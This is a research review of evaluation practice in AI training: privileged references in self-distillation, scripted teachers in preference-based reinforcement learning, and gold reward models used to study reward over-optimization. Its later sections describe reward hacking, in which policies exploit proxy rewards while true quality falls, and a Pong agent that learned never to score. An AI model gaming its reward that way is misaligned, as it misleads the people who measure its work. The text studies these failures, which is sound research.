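Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separate the effect of the solution from the effect of distillation. They gave each of 5,319 mathematical problems six references, which they call views. All six end with the same correct answer, but the reasoning ranges from none to a full trace averaging 4,916 tokens. For 6 × (5 − 2) + 4, the view called the gist has a sentence on the order of operations, while the full trace includes hesitation and double-checking before reaching 22.

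Zhang and colleagues' main student was Qwen3-1.7B, which can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning (thinking mode). They used a common training setup in which the student answered directly and the teacher scored those answers in thinking mode. They then tested the student in thinking mode, without a reference solution.

They added two controls. In the reference-free control, the teacher receives only the problem, and everything else stays the same. In the wrong-answer control, it receives the answer to a different problem.

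| What the teacher receives besides the problem | Mean length in tokens | Gain on 384 test problems, step 100 | Gain on 90 competition problems, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| Gist | 76 | 2.15 | 4.35 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.80 | 3.61 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.54 | 3.61 |
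| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 | 2.29 |

*Percentage-point gains over the untrained model, from one to four training runs per row.*

The untrained model solved 80.2% of the test problems. Training with the polished solution raised this by 3.10 points, but 1.80 of those points also appeared without any reference:

gain over the untrained model (3.10) = gain without the reference (1.80) + what the reference adds (1.30)

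An experimenter who compared the student only with the untrained model would credit the solution with more than twice its actual contribution. Even the 1.30-point estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.20 to 2.41, excludes zero, but Zhang and colleagues tested six views. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would look significant about a quarter of the time. In the comparison of all six, the polished solution had a p-value of 0.024. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of six p-values by six, which raises it to about 0.15, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

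The reference helped more with SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family. At step 50, students trained with the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than those trained without a reference, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. By step 100, both groups had fallen below the untrained model, by 2.2 points with the trace and 5.3 without it. The trace therefore prevented about three points of loss, though a comparison with the untrained model alone would suggest that it did harm.

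Distillation can work without a reference because the teacher still differs from the student. The student answers directly, and the teacher scores those answers in thinking mode. Both modes use the same parameters, so learning from these scores may make the model's existing reasoning skills easier to use. The gains fit this explanation, as they were largest on problems that the model, before distillation, never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode.

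The value of a reference also depends on how researchers test the student. When the trained Qwen students answered directly, those trained without a reference scored 10.8 points higher than those trained with the full trace. But the students trained without a reference also wrote longer answers, and they scored lower than the other group when Zhang and colleagues graded only the first 4,096 tokens.

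### Solutions to other problems

Researchers can also test the effect of a reference solution by replacing it with a solution to a different problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) did this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* and told the teacher that the example was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 28% before training, 45% after training with the correct solutions and 56% after training with solutions to other problems.

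*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found a similar pattern across four mathematics benchmarks. With a teacher that answered directly, training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solutions, and to 67.6% when it saw mismatched ones. With a teacher in thinking mode, the model averaged 59.4% with the correct solutions and 60.3% with none. Smaller models benefited from the correct solution on some mathematics benchmarks, but the smallest did better without it on all three science benchmarks.

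Both studies trained each version only once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs with the same reference differed by up to 1.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, and by up to 7 points for SmolLM3-3B when it answered directly. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of one point. It is less likely to explain gaps of eight or eleven, but single runs can't rule it out.

The text given to the teacher still matters. Ichihara and colleagues ran further tests on Qwen3-4B, with teacher and student both answering directly. The untrained model scored 23% on the 2024 AIME. Showing the teacher the same algebra example throughout training raised the score to 36%, even when the example contained an error. Scores fell below the untrained model's when the example only worked out 1 + 1 (5%) or came from physics (19%). The teacher seems to need a substantial mathematical solution,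 but it need not be for the problem being solved.

With no example, the score fell to 1%. This is odd, because a teacher with the same prompt and mode as the student would make the same predictions at the start, leaving the student nothing to learn from it. Something else in the training presumably made the student worse. This control is therefore a poor measure of what distillation achieves on its own, and the drop is weaker evidence for worked solutions than it seems.

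Zhang and colleagues found that unrelated references did worse than genuine ones. Replacing the polished solution or the key points with text of similar length from another problem lowered scores by about two points, and both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Their student was smaller and their teacher worked in thinking mode, which may explain the disagreement. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, also found that the best kind of reference varies with the student's size and the task. The initial divergence between teacher and student did not predict which kind of reference would work best.

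### Longer attempts and earlier stopping

Training had improved Zhang and colleagues' student model, but it made the model worse when they switched to thinking mode for training. They kept the problems, references and tests the same and let the student, Qwen3-1.7B, write attempts of up to about 20,000 tokens.

| Reference | Trained on short direct answers | Trained on long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
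| Correct answer only | 83.6 | 75.2 |
| Polished solution | 84.6 | 77.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 82.4 | 75.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent at step 50. The untrained model scored 80.2.*

SmolLM3-3B showed the same reversal with the full trace. It scored 82.2% before training, 84.8% after training on short attempts, and 78.0% after training on long ones. When teacher and student are both in thinking mode, their initial difference comes from the reference. So the privileged signal made the students worse in the setting where it had the most influence.

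The cause is still uncertain because several things changed at once. The loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which included all of a short answer but only the beginning of a long one. The teacher's scoring also changed. With the full trace, it penalized correct short answers less than incorrect ones, but penalized correct long answers more than incorrect ones. This pattern weakened when Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 1,024 tokens, the part used for training. Another possible cause is that the teacher penalizes words such as "wait" and "check", which often come before a correction. But it also penalized them in short answers, and removing that penalty during short-answer training barely changed how often the student used those words or how well it scored.

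If the short loss window caused the problem, covering more of each long attempt should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the full trace, extending the window to 4,096 tokens in one version and spreading four smaller windows across the reasoning in another. They chose when to stop training each version by its score on a separate set of labelled problems. Both new versions scored 79.2% on the test, about four points above the original's 75.1%.

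But the new versions had stopped training at step 25 and the original at step 50. The original scored 78.3% at step 25, so about three of the four points came from stopping earlier. At every matched step, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. All the versions also stayed below the untrained model's 80.2%. A control without the privileged signal therefore has to match the stopping point as well as the student's attempts and the teacher's mode. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in training time can be mistaken for an effect of the signal.

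## Preference labels computed from the true reward

Researchers developed preference-based reinforcement learning for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write the reward function. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices. To test such a method, researchers usually take a task that already has a reward function and hide that function from the agent. A program called a scripted teacher replaces the person. It adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. After training, researchers use the same reward function to score the agent.

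The true reward is therefore available only in research. Someone training a robot to scramble eggs doesn't have it, and if they did, they could train on it directly. Experiments with real people show that scripted labels often make a method look better than it would be in use, but sometimes make it look worse.

### The first comparison of people and programs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the usual design. An agent learns from a reward model's output while people compare one- to two-second clips of the agent's latest behaviour. The reward model is fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the summed predicted reward of each clip. In parallel experiments, a "synthetic oracle" replaced the people.

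The oracle never makes the errors that the Bradley–Terry formula allows for in people's choices. It also satisfies the reward model's main assumption, that a clip is as good as the sum of its rewards, because the researchers programmed it to judge clips by that sum.

Even when the reward is hidden, an agent can learn about its task from the way episodes end. In many simulators, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent some information about what to avoid. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

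On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 oracle labels gave results close to those of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient on every task except Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. Human labels did clearly better there, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning.

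On most of the seven Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom earns a reward. People gave credit for any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

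The results from human labels come from a single run per task, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the labels. Christiano and colleagues used only oracle labels when they tested which parts of their method mattered.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports experiments on tasks without a reward function. In one, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The researchers had no reward to score the backflips with, so they published videos instead. The paper describes tasks like this as the ones where the method would be useful in practice.

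### Simulated mistakes

A teacher that never errs is unrealistic, so the benchmark *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes five imperfect teachers as well as a perfect one.

| Teacher | Human behaviour it models | How the program answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Inconsistency | Chooses at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
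| Mistake | Accidental errors | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declining to compare two bad clips | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Seeing no real difference | Answers "equal" if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Remembering the end of a clip best | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

*In a 50-step clip, the myopic teacher's last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.*

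The teachers still compute every answer from the true reward. The skip and equal teachers need more information about that reward than the oracle does, because Lee and colleagues set their thresholds at a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over a clip of the same length, and a person watching two clips would not know that average.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On a difficult walking task, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which suggests that forcing a choice between similar clips can harm learning.

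The benchmark can therefore expose a method that tolerates no errors, but it can't show what happens when people judge by something the reward leaves out. Random errors partly cancel as labels accumulate. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reversed 30% of labels at random and found that doubling the number of labels raised its method's success at pressing a button from 39% to 80%. But more labels would not remove a consistent difference between what people want and what the reward measures.

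Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to train the one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' answers differed from those of a reward function written by experts nearly 40% of the time, more often than in any of the simulated tests. The reward function is only an attempt to describe a good backflip, so a difference isn't necessarily the student's mistake. With the new algorithm, the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels. It did much worse with an earlier algorithm. Cheng and colleagues say the gap between real human errors and B-Pref's simulated ones needs further study.

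### When the labels change the ranking

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared scripted and human labels for three reward models on the same twelve datasets. Each dataset contains recordings of a simulated robot, and the agent learns from these without acting in the simulator. The human labels came from the researchers, who compared pairs of three-second clips.

The two older models give every step a reward and add the rewards with equal weight. One bases the reward only on the current state and action, and the other also uses the earlier part of the clip. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer uses the earlier steps too, but it learns how much weight to give each step, so a fall, for example, can count for more than the steps around it.

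| Tasks | True reward | Older model, current step only | Older model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (finding a goal in a maze) | 58.8 | 26.3 → 20.2 | 39.0 → 24.3 | 50.0 → 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 79.6 → 62.4 | 85.6 → 71.0 | 80.1 → 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 → 72.8 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 77.6 → 74.7 |

*Average scores with scripted labels, then with human labels, over eight runs. For the first two groups, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert; for the robot arm, the score is the success rate in per cent.*

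Both older models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in all three groups, while the Preference Transformer changed little. For walking and hopping, the labels also changed which method did best. The older model with memory was 5 points ahead of the Preference Transformer with scripted labels but 13 points behind with human labels, so a researcher with only scripted labels would have picked the older model.

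These averages depend on a few tasks with unstable results, though. The whole drop for walking and hopping comes from the two hopping datasets. On the two walking datasets, both older models did slightly better with human labels. The hopping results also varied widely between runs, and with human labels the simplest model averaged 12 on one dataset with a standard deviation of 30. The Preference Transformer was also less steady in AntMaze than its average suggests. Human labels raised its score on one large maze dataset from 23 to 42 and lowered it on the other from 45 to 20.

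A robot trained on human labels can score lower without being worse. The benchmark scores every agent with its own reward, so an agent that does what people asked for loses points wherever that reward differs from their preferences. Kim and colleagues defend this scoring on the grounds that the labelers were experts who knew the tasks. They also compared the trained agents by eye, without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred those trained with the Preference Transformer.

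### Where the robot is heading

Kim and colleagues found that, on every task they checked, the scripted teacher often disagreed with the people. One cause was the robot's direction of travel, which the scripted teacher did not account for. In AntMaze, people were told to mark down an ant that was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer than the other ant. In another comparison, the scripted teacher chose an ant that was closer to the goal but lying on its back.

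Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, offer a general account of such judgements. They propose that people respond to regret, which is how much worse a clip went than the best behaviour from the same starting point. In a predictable environment,

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the highest return an agent could still get from that state. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies with negative regret in place of summed reward.

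Suppose an ant gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so V is minus the number of steps left. Ant A starts 3 steps from the goal and walks 2 steps away from it. Ant B starts 10 steps from the goal and walks 2 steps toward it.

| | Summed reward | V at start | V at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant A, walking away | −2 | −3 | −5 | 4 |
| Ant B, walking toward the goal | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |

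Judged by summed reward, the clips are equally good. The regret model predicts that people will choose ant B 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and that reward functions learned with the regret model led to better performance. They used simple grid worlds and left tests with deep learning to later research. A program could label clips by regret, but it would need the best achievable return from every state. Computing that requires the true reward and a solution to the task, so such a teacher would have even more privileged information than an ordinary scripted one.

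If people do judge by regret, a method that assumes they judge by summed reward learns the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. An action's optimal advantage is how much taking it changes the best achievable return. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A model fitted to regret-based choices learns these advantages, and the developer then uses them as if they were rewards. An experiment with an ordinary scripted teacher can't reveal this problem because the teacher's labels do come from summed reward.

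People's choices may also depend on what they think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller choosing between a risky action and a safe one. For example, someone who thinks a robot can keep its balance may prefer a short route along a ledge, while someone who expects it to fall will prefer the long way round. If the labeller is wrong about the robot's abilities, the labels can lead to a worse policy. A scripted teacher's labels don't depend on beliefs about the agent's abilities, because they are computed from the true reward.

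### Scripted labels can also make a method look worse

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) trained policies directly on preferences and compared them with two versions of the Preference Transformer, which used the same kind of reward model but different reinforcement learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. The direct method and the IQL version scored about the same with scripted labels as with human labels, but the CQL version did much worse with scripted labels.

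The error from using scripted labels therefore has no fixed direction, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. It can also depend on the algorithm that learns from the reward model. An and colleagues conclude that scripted and human labels are not interchangeable.

An and colleagues also left AntMaze out of their tests because of a bug. In the recordings, the goal moves from one episode to the next, but the simulator always puts it in the same place. When they fixed this, the average score of IQL trained on the true reward fell from 61 to 7. Kim and colleagues' AntMaze scores are close to those from the faulty version. The bug would affect all of Kim and colleagues' reward models, so it doesn't by itself explain why the older ones did worse with labels from people, but the scores are poor evidence that policies trained with any of these models can reach a goal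 that moves.

### Scripted labels in recent research

Scripted labels are still the norm. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) call their method "reward-free" because the model never receives a reward, but they say that in controlled tests the preferences may come from a hidden reward function, "as is standard in preference-based RL". Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the first might think that the experiments used no reward.

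Other recent studies make the simulated people more varied. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who weigh features of the robot's behaviour differently, then adds B-Pref's kind of noise, which changes 16% or 28% of the labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) includes simulated experts who tend to give the wrong answer. It uses synthetic labels so that the researchers know the true ranking and each expert's reliability, and can check whether a method has identified the bad experts. That check would be hard with real experts, but the simulation doesn't show how often real experts behave this way.

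Direct comparisons of scripted and human labels are less common. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one on seven datasets. It uses Kim and colleagues' human labels for walking and hopping, and labels from four people outside robotics for the robot arm. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. The whole difference came from the two walking datasets, where scores were lower with human labels, at 91 instead of 108 on one and 59 instead of 66 on the other. On the other five datasets, scores differed by less than 4 points, and the average was slightly higher with human labels.

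*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only scripted labels in its main experiments and tries crowd-sourced ones in an appendix. It suggests that labels from many people may reflect conflicting standards that its algorithms may be unable to capture, and leaves this problem to future work.

### The cost of asking people

Lee and colleagues defend scripted teachers as a way to test methods quickly and measure the results exactly. Christiano and colleagues' human contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, one person would need about 11 hours to provide 10,000 labels, one of the budgets B-Pref uses for a robot-arm task. Ten runs each of two algorithms would take about 220 hours for that task alone. Researchers can't simply reuse the labels from one run in the next, because each agent produces its own clips. Christiano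 and colleagues found that collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever.

Scripted labels are also repeatable. Two laboratories can give their algorithms exactly the same teacher, whereas two groups of contractors will label differently. Some studies of chatbots similarly use a language model in place of the human rater.

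The effort of human labeling is a weaker reason to use scripted labels when the agent learns from fixed recordings, because people need to label each dataset only once. Labeling took Kim and colleagues at most ten minutes for most of their datasets and one to two hours for the others. They used the same labels for all three reward models and all eight runs, and later researchers have reused them. Such a study can use human labels for its main results and reserve scripted labels for questions that need a known answer, such as how performance changes with the error rate.

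### Settings chosen with the reward at hand

When people replace the scripted teacher, researchers can still use the true reward for model selection. They can use it to tune the many settings of a preference-based method, including the learning rate, the number of labels and how often to ask for them.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every setting of every algorithm separately for each task. Tuning requires a score, and the benchmark's score is the true reward or the task's success rate. For one algorithm on the robot-arm tasks, they chose from four intervals between rounds of questions and five numbers of questions per round, or 20 combinations. If the true success rates of these combinations had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would be about 9 points above the average.

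Even when every method is tuned equally against the true reward, the comparison is unfair to users who don't have that reward, because the methods that are hardest to tune gain the most. A method that works reasonably well at any setting gains little from tuning, but it may be the better choice for those users.

The number of labels can also depend on hidden information. Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels for each task when the simulated error rate reached 20%, and doubled it again for a hammering task at 30%. They knew the error rate because they had set it, but a user would have to estimate it without knowing the right answers. An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 human labels available for one walking dataset, after finding that these were enough for reasonable performance.

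Default settings can also come from earlier work that used the true reward. Kim and colleagues used the original settings for IQL, which was developed on tasks with known rewards. Christiano and colleagues used settings that worked for ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only the one that controls how much the agent explores. This helps less than a new search for each task. A user could copy the same defaults, though they may suit a new task less well than the benchmarks.

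Imitation learning has the same problem, although it needs no reward for training. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), a search program tried many settings for each algorithm. During training, it repeatedly measured each version's average reward over ten attempts and kept the highest average. The true reward therefore helped to choose both the settings and the point in training at which to judge them. With such a small sample, the search also favoured lucky results.

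Researchers can choose some settings without the true reward. Christiano and colleagues held back about a third of the comparisons from each copy of the reward model and adjusted how strongly training discouraged complicated reward functions, keeping the error on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the rest. Anyone with human labels can do the same. But this check only tests whether the reward model predicts people's choices, and an agent can still exploit a mistake that those comparisons don't cover.

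A user can choose between finished agents by asking people to compare them directly, as Kim and colleagues did in 40 trials. A win rate from 40 trials has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the comparison can identify a clearly better agent but can't reliably distinguish between 20 similar settings.

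## Language models standing in for human raters

A chatbot has no built-in reward that a scripted teacher could add up, so researchers who study how chatbot training goes wrong often use a second language model as the rater, first to label the training data and later to score the result. This makes experiments affordable, but it also lets researchers check the true score at every step of training, which a developer working with real people cannot do.

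### A reward model treated as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure over-optimization, which is training so hard against an imperfect reward that the true quality of the outputs falls. Because this takes far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers call such a stand-in a gold reward model. The experiment has four steps:

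1. A starting model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scores both answers, and the program marks the higher-scoring one as preferred.
2. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimize the answers against the proxy alone. They use either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
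4. The gold model scores the optimized answers.

A developer can carry out the first three steps with human labelers in place of the gold model. The fourth is harder because it requires a precise measure of true quality at every stage of optimization.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gold score:

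best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

R is the improvement over the starting model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted scores well up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy size, but b was smaller for larger proxies.

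Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers by proxy score would partly select for favorable noise, but true quality would still rise.

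Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found direct evidence for this explanation. They compared answers produced during training with the starting model's answers. When every word in an answer was possible in context according to their model of the proxy's training data, the proxy agreed with the gold model 76% of the time. Agreement fell to 58% for other answers, which became more common as training went on.

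### The best place to stop

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b − b ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. With invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7 and falls to about 0.98 at d = 5. The last column shows a larger proxy with b = 0.4.

| d | Gold score, b = 0.5 | Gold score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
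| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.55 |

*Invented values, with a = 1 in both columns.*

The proxy score would keep rising down both columns. Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but they could not fit it well enough to predict it. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell whether to stop at 2.7 or 4.5. The gold score shows where to stop, but it exists only in the experiment, so the best stopping point is research-only information.

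The usual protection against over-optimization needs the same information. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the model's KL divergence from the starting model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still did this as of 2026. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It held the model at a smaller d but did not raise the gold score at a given d. They warn that this result may depend heavily on other training settings.

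Suppose a team tries four penalty strengths and the runs end at d = 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the curve with b = 0.5. Their gold scores are 1.31, 1.35, 1.23 and 0.98. Using the gold model to choose a run gives a gold score of 1.35, and choosing at random gives 1.22 on average. Choosing the run with the highest proxy score gives 0.98, the lowest of the four.

The gold score can also fail to show some over-optimization. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, a chatbot that learns to sound confident will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is this gap between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results may not transfer to real raters.

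### Checking the simulation against people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated human rater and tested it against real ones. They created 13 simulated annotators by giving several commercial language models different prompts and examples, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with about $300 for human ones.

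They then ran the same training methods twice, once with simulated annotators labelling the training data and judging the results, and once with crowdworkers doing both. The simulated annotators' final judging left out the random flips. The score was the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the model's answer to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
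|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n answers) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |

*Win rates in per cent, with standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points. The two models trained only on example answers used no preference labels.*

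The rank correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.98. That figure includes models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Those models also test only the simulated judges, not the simulated training labels. Without them the correlation is 0.94, the value obtained when two rankings of six models differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair.

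Only four of the six methods learned from preference labels. They ranked in the same order both times, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Dubois and colleagues also left two methods out of the human evaluation because they had done badly in development, so the comparison could not show whether the simulation had underrated them.

The size of the improvements was less consistent. Reinforcement learning gained about 10 points over the starting model in simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error.

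### A rater that is too consistent

Dubois and colleagues also tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the rater. They first report that it matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Later in the paper, they attribute the 65% to the pool of 13 annotators and report 68% for one of the GPT-4 prompts. By either figure, a single GPT-4 rater agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

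The single GPT-4 rater gave the wrong picture of over-optimization. With human raters, the win rate rose as training continued and then fell. The 13 simulated annotators, with some labels flipped at random, reproduced this pattern. When the single GPT-4 rater both provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate did not fall. A researcher relying on that rater would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer. The researcher would also have ranked best-of-1,024 sampling well above reinforcement learning, although people preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning.

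The likely reason is that GPT-4 was much more consistent than people. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a rater's label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people, 43% for the simulated annotators with flips and 10% for GPT-4. Inconsistent labels produce a worse proxy, which is easier to over-optimize. In further tests, over-optimization was strongest when the 13 annotators and the random flips were combined, but the flips alone also seemed to produce it.

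Agreement with people is therefore a poor way to choose a simulated rater for such experiments. If a rater agrees with people 65% of the time, flipping a quarter of its labels at random lowers its agreement to 57.5%, but here the flipping made the simulation more realistic.

A realistic simulation is not necessarily a good source of training data. In simulation, reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels appeared to gain 10 points. But when people judged the best model trained this way, its win rate was 43%, slightly below the starting model's 44%. A similar model trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50%. One trained on human labels reached 55%, as the simulation had predicted in showing that reinforcement learning would work well once people supplied the labels.

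### Who judges in recent studies

Research on over-optimization still commonly uses gold reward models, but it now also uses language models prompted to act as judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well when GPT-4's verdicts served as the true score.

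In 2025, Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which examines repeated rounds of labelling and training, used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) treated its gold model's judgments as true, although it reports that the model matched held-out preference labels only 75.2% of the time.

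Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used an 8-billion-parameter gold model for summaries and GPT-4.1 Nano for general instructions. Their method favours solutions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward, because they expect the proxy to be more accurate for those solutions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

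| Study | True judge | How it handles the amount of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 8B gold model | Compares several KL penalties by gold score |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | 7B gold model | Plots the gold score against KL divergence |
| *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* | 8B gold model, also GPT-4o mini | Tries three penalty strengths |
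| Ackermann and colleagues | 8B gold model or GPT-4.1 Nano | For general instructions, searches for the best strength of each method and stops by win rate in training |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B gold model | Picks n at the highest gold score |

*B stands for billion parameters.*

Researchers thus often use the true judge to set how far optimization goes, or at least to identify the best setting. Aouad and colleagues do this openly, since they want to know the best score that a given amount of preference data allows. For general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of every method for each model size, which makes the comparison fairer. But the win rates in that experiment are based on GPT-4.1 Nano's judgments, so the true judge seems to have been used to choose when to stop as well. Their largest model won 59.2% of comparisons with their method and 52.8% with a KL penalty.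 A developer without the judge might not find the settings that produced either result.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the right strength for a KL penalty is hard to determine. They also tested a method that holds the proxy score near a limit found in earlier experiments. The proxy score stayed near the limit, but the gold score kept changing, so they conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when over-optimization begins.

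*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) comes closer to practical conditions. Its method combines several models and sets their weights using a small number of samples with gold scores, because developers generally can't consult the true reward as often as they like. People could supply such a sample for an ordinary chatbot. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers cost $242 for each model evaluated, so judging 20 versions would cost about $4,800. The difference between any two win rates would still have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so developers could notice a collapse in the win rate but not find its exact peak.

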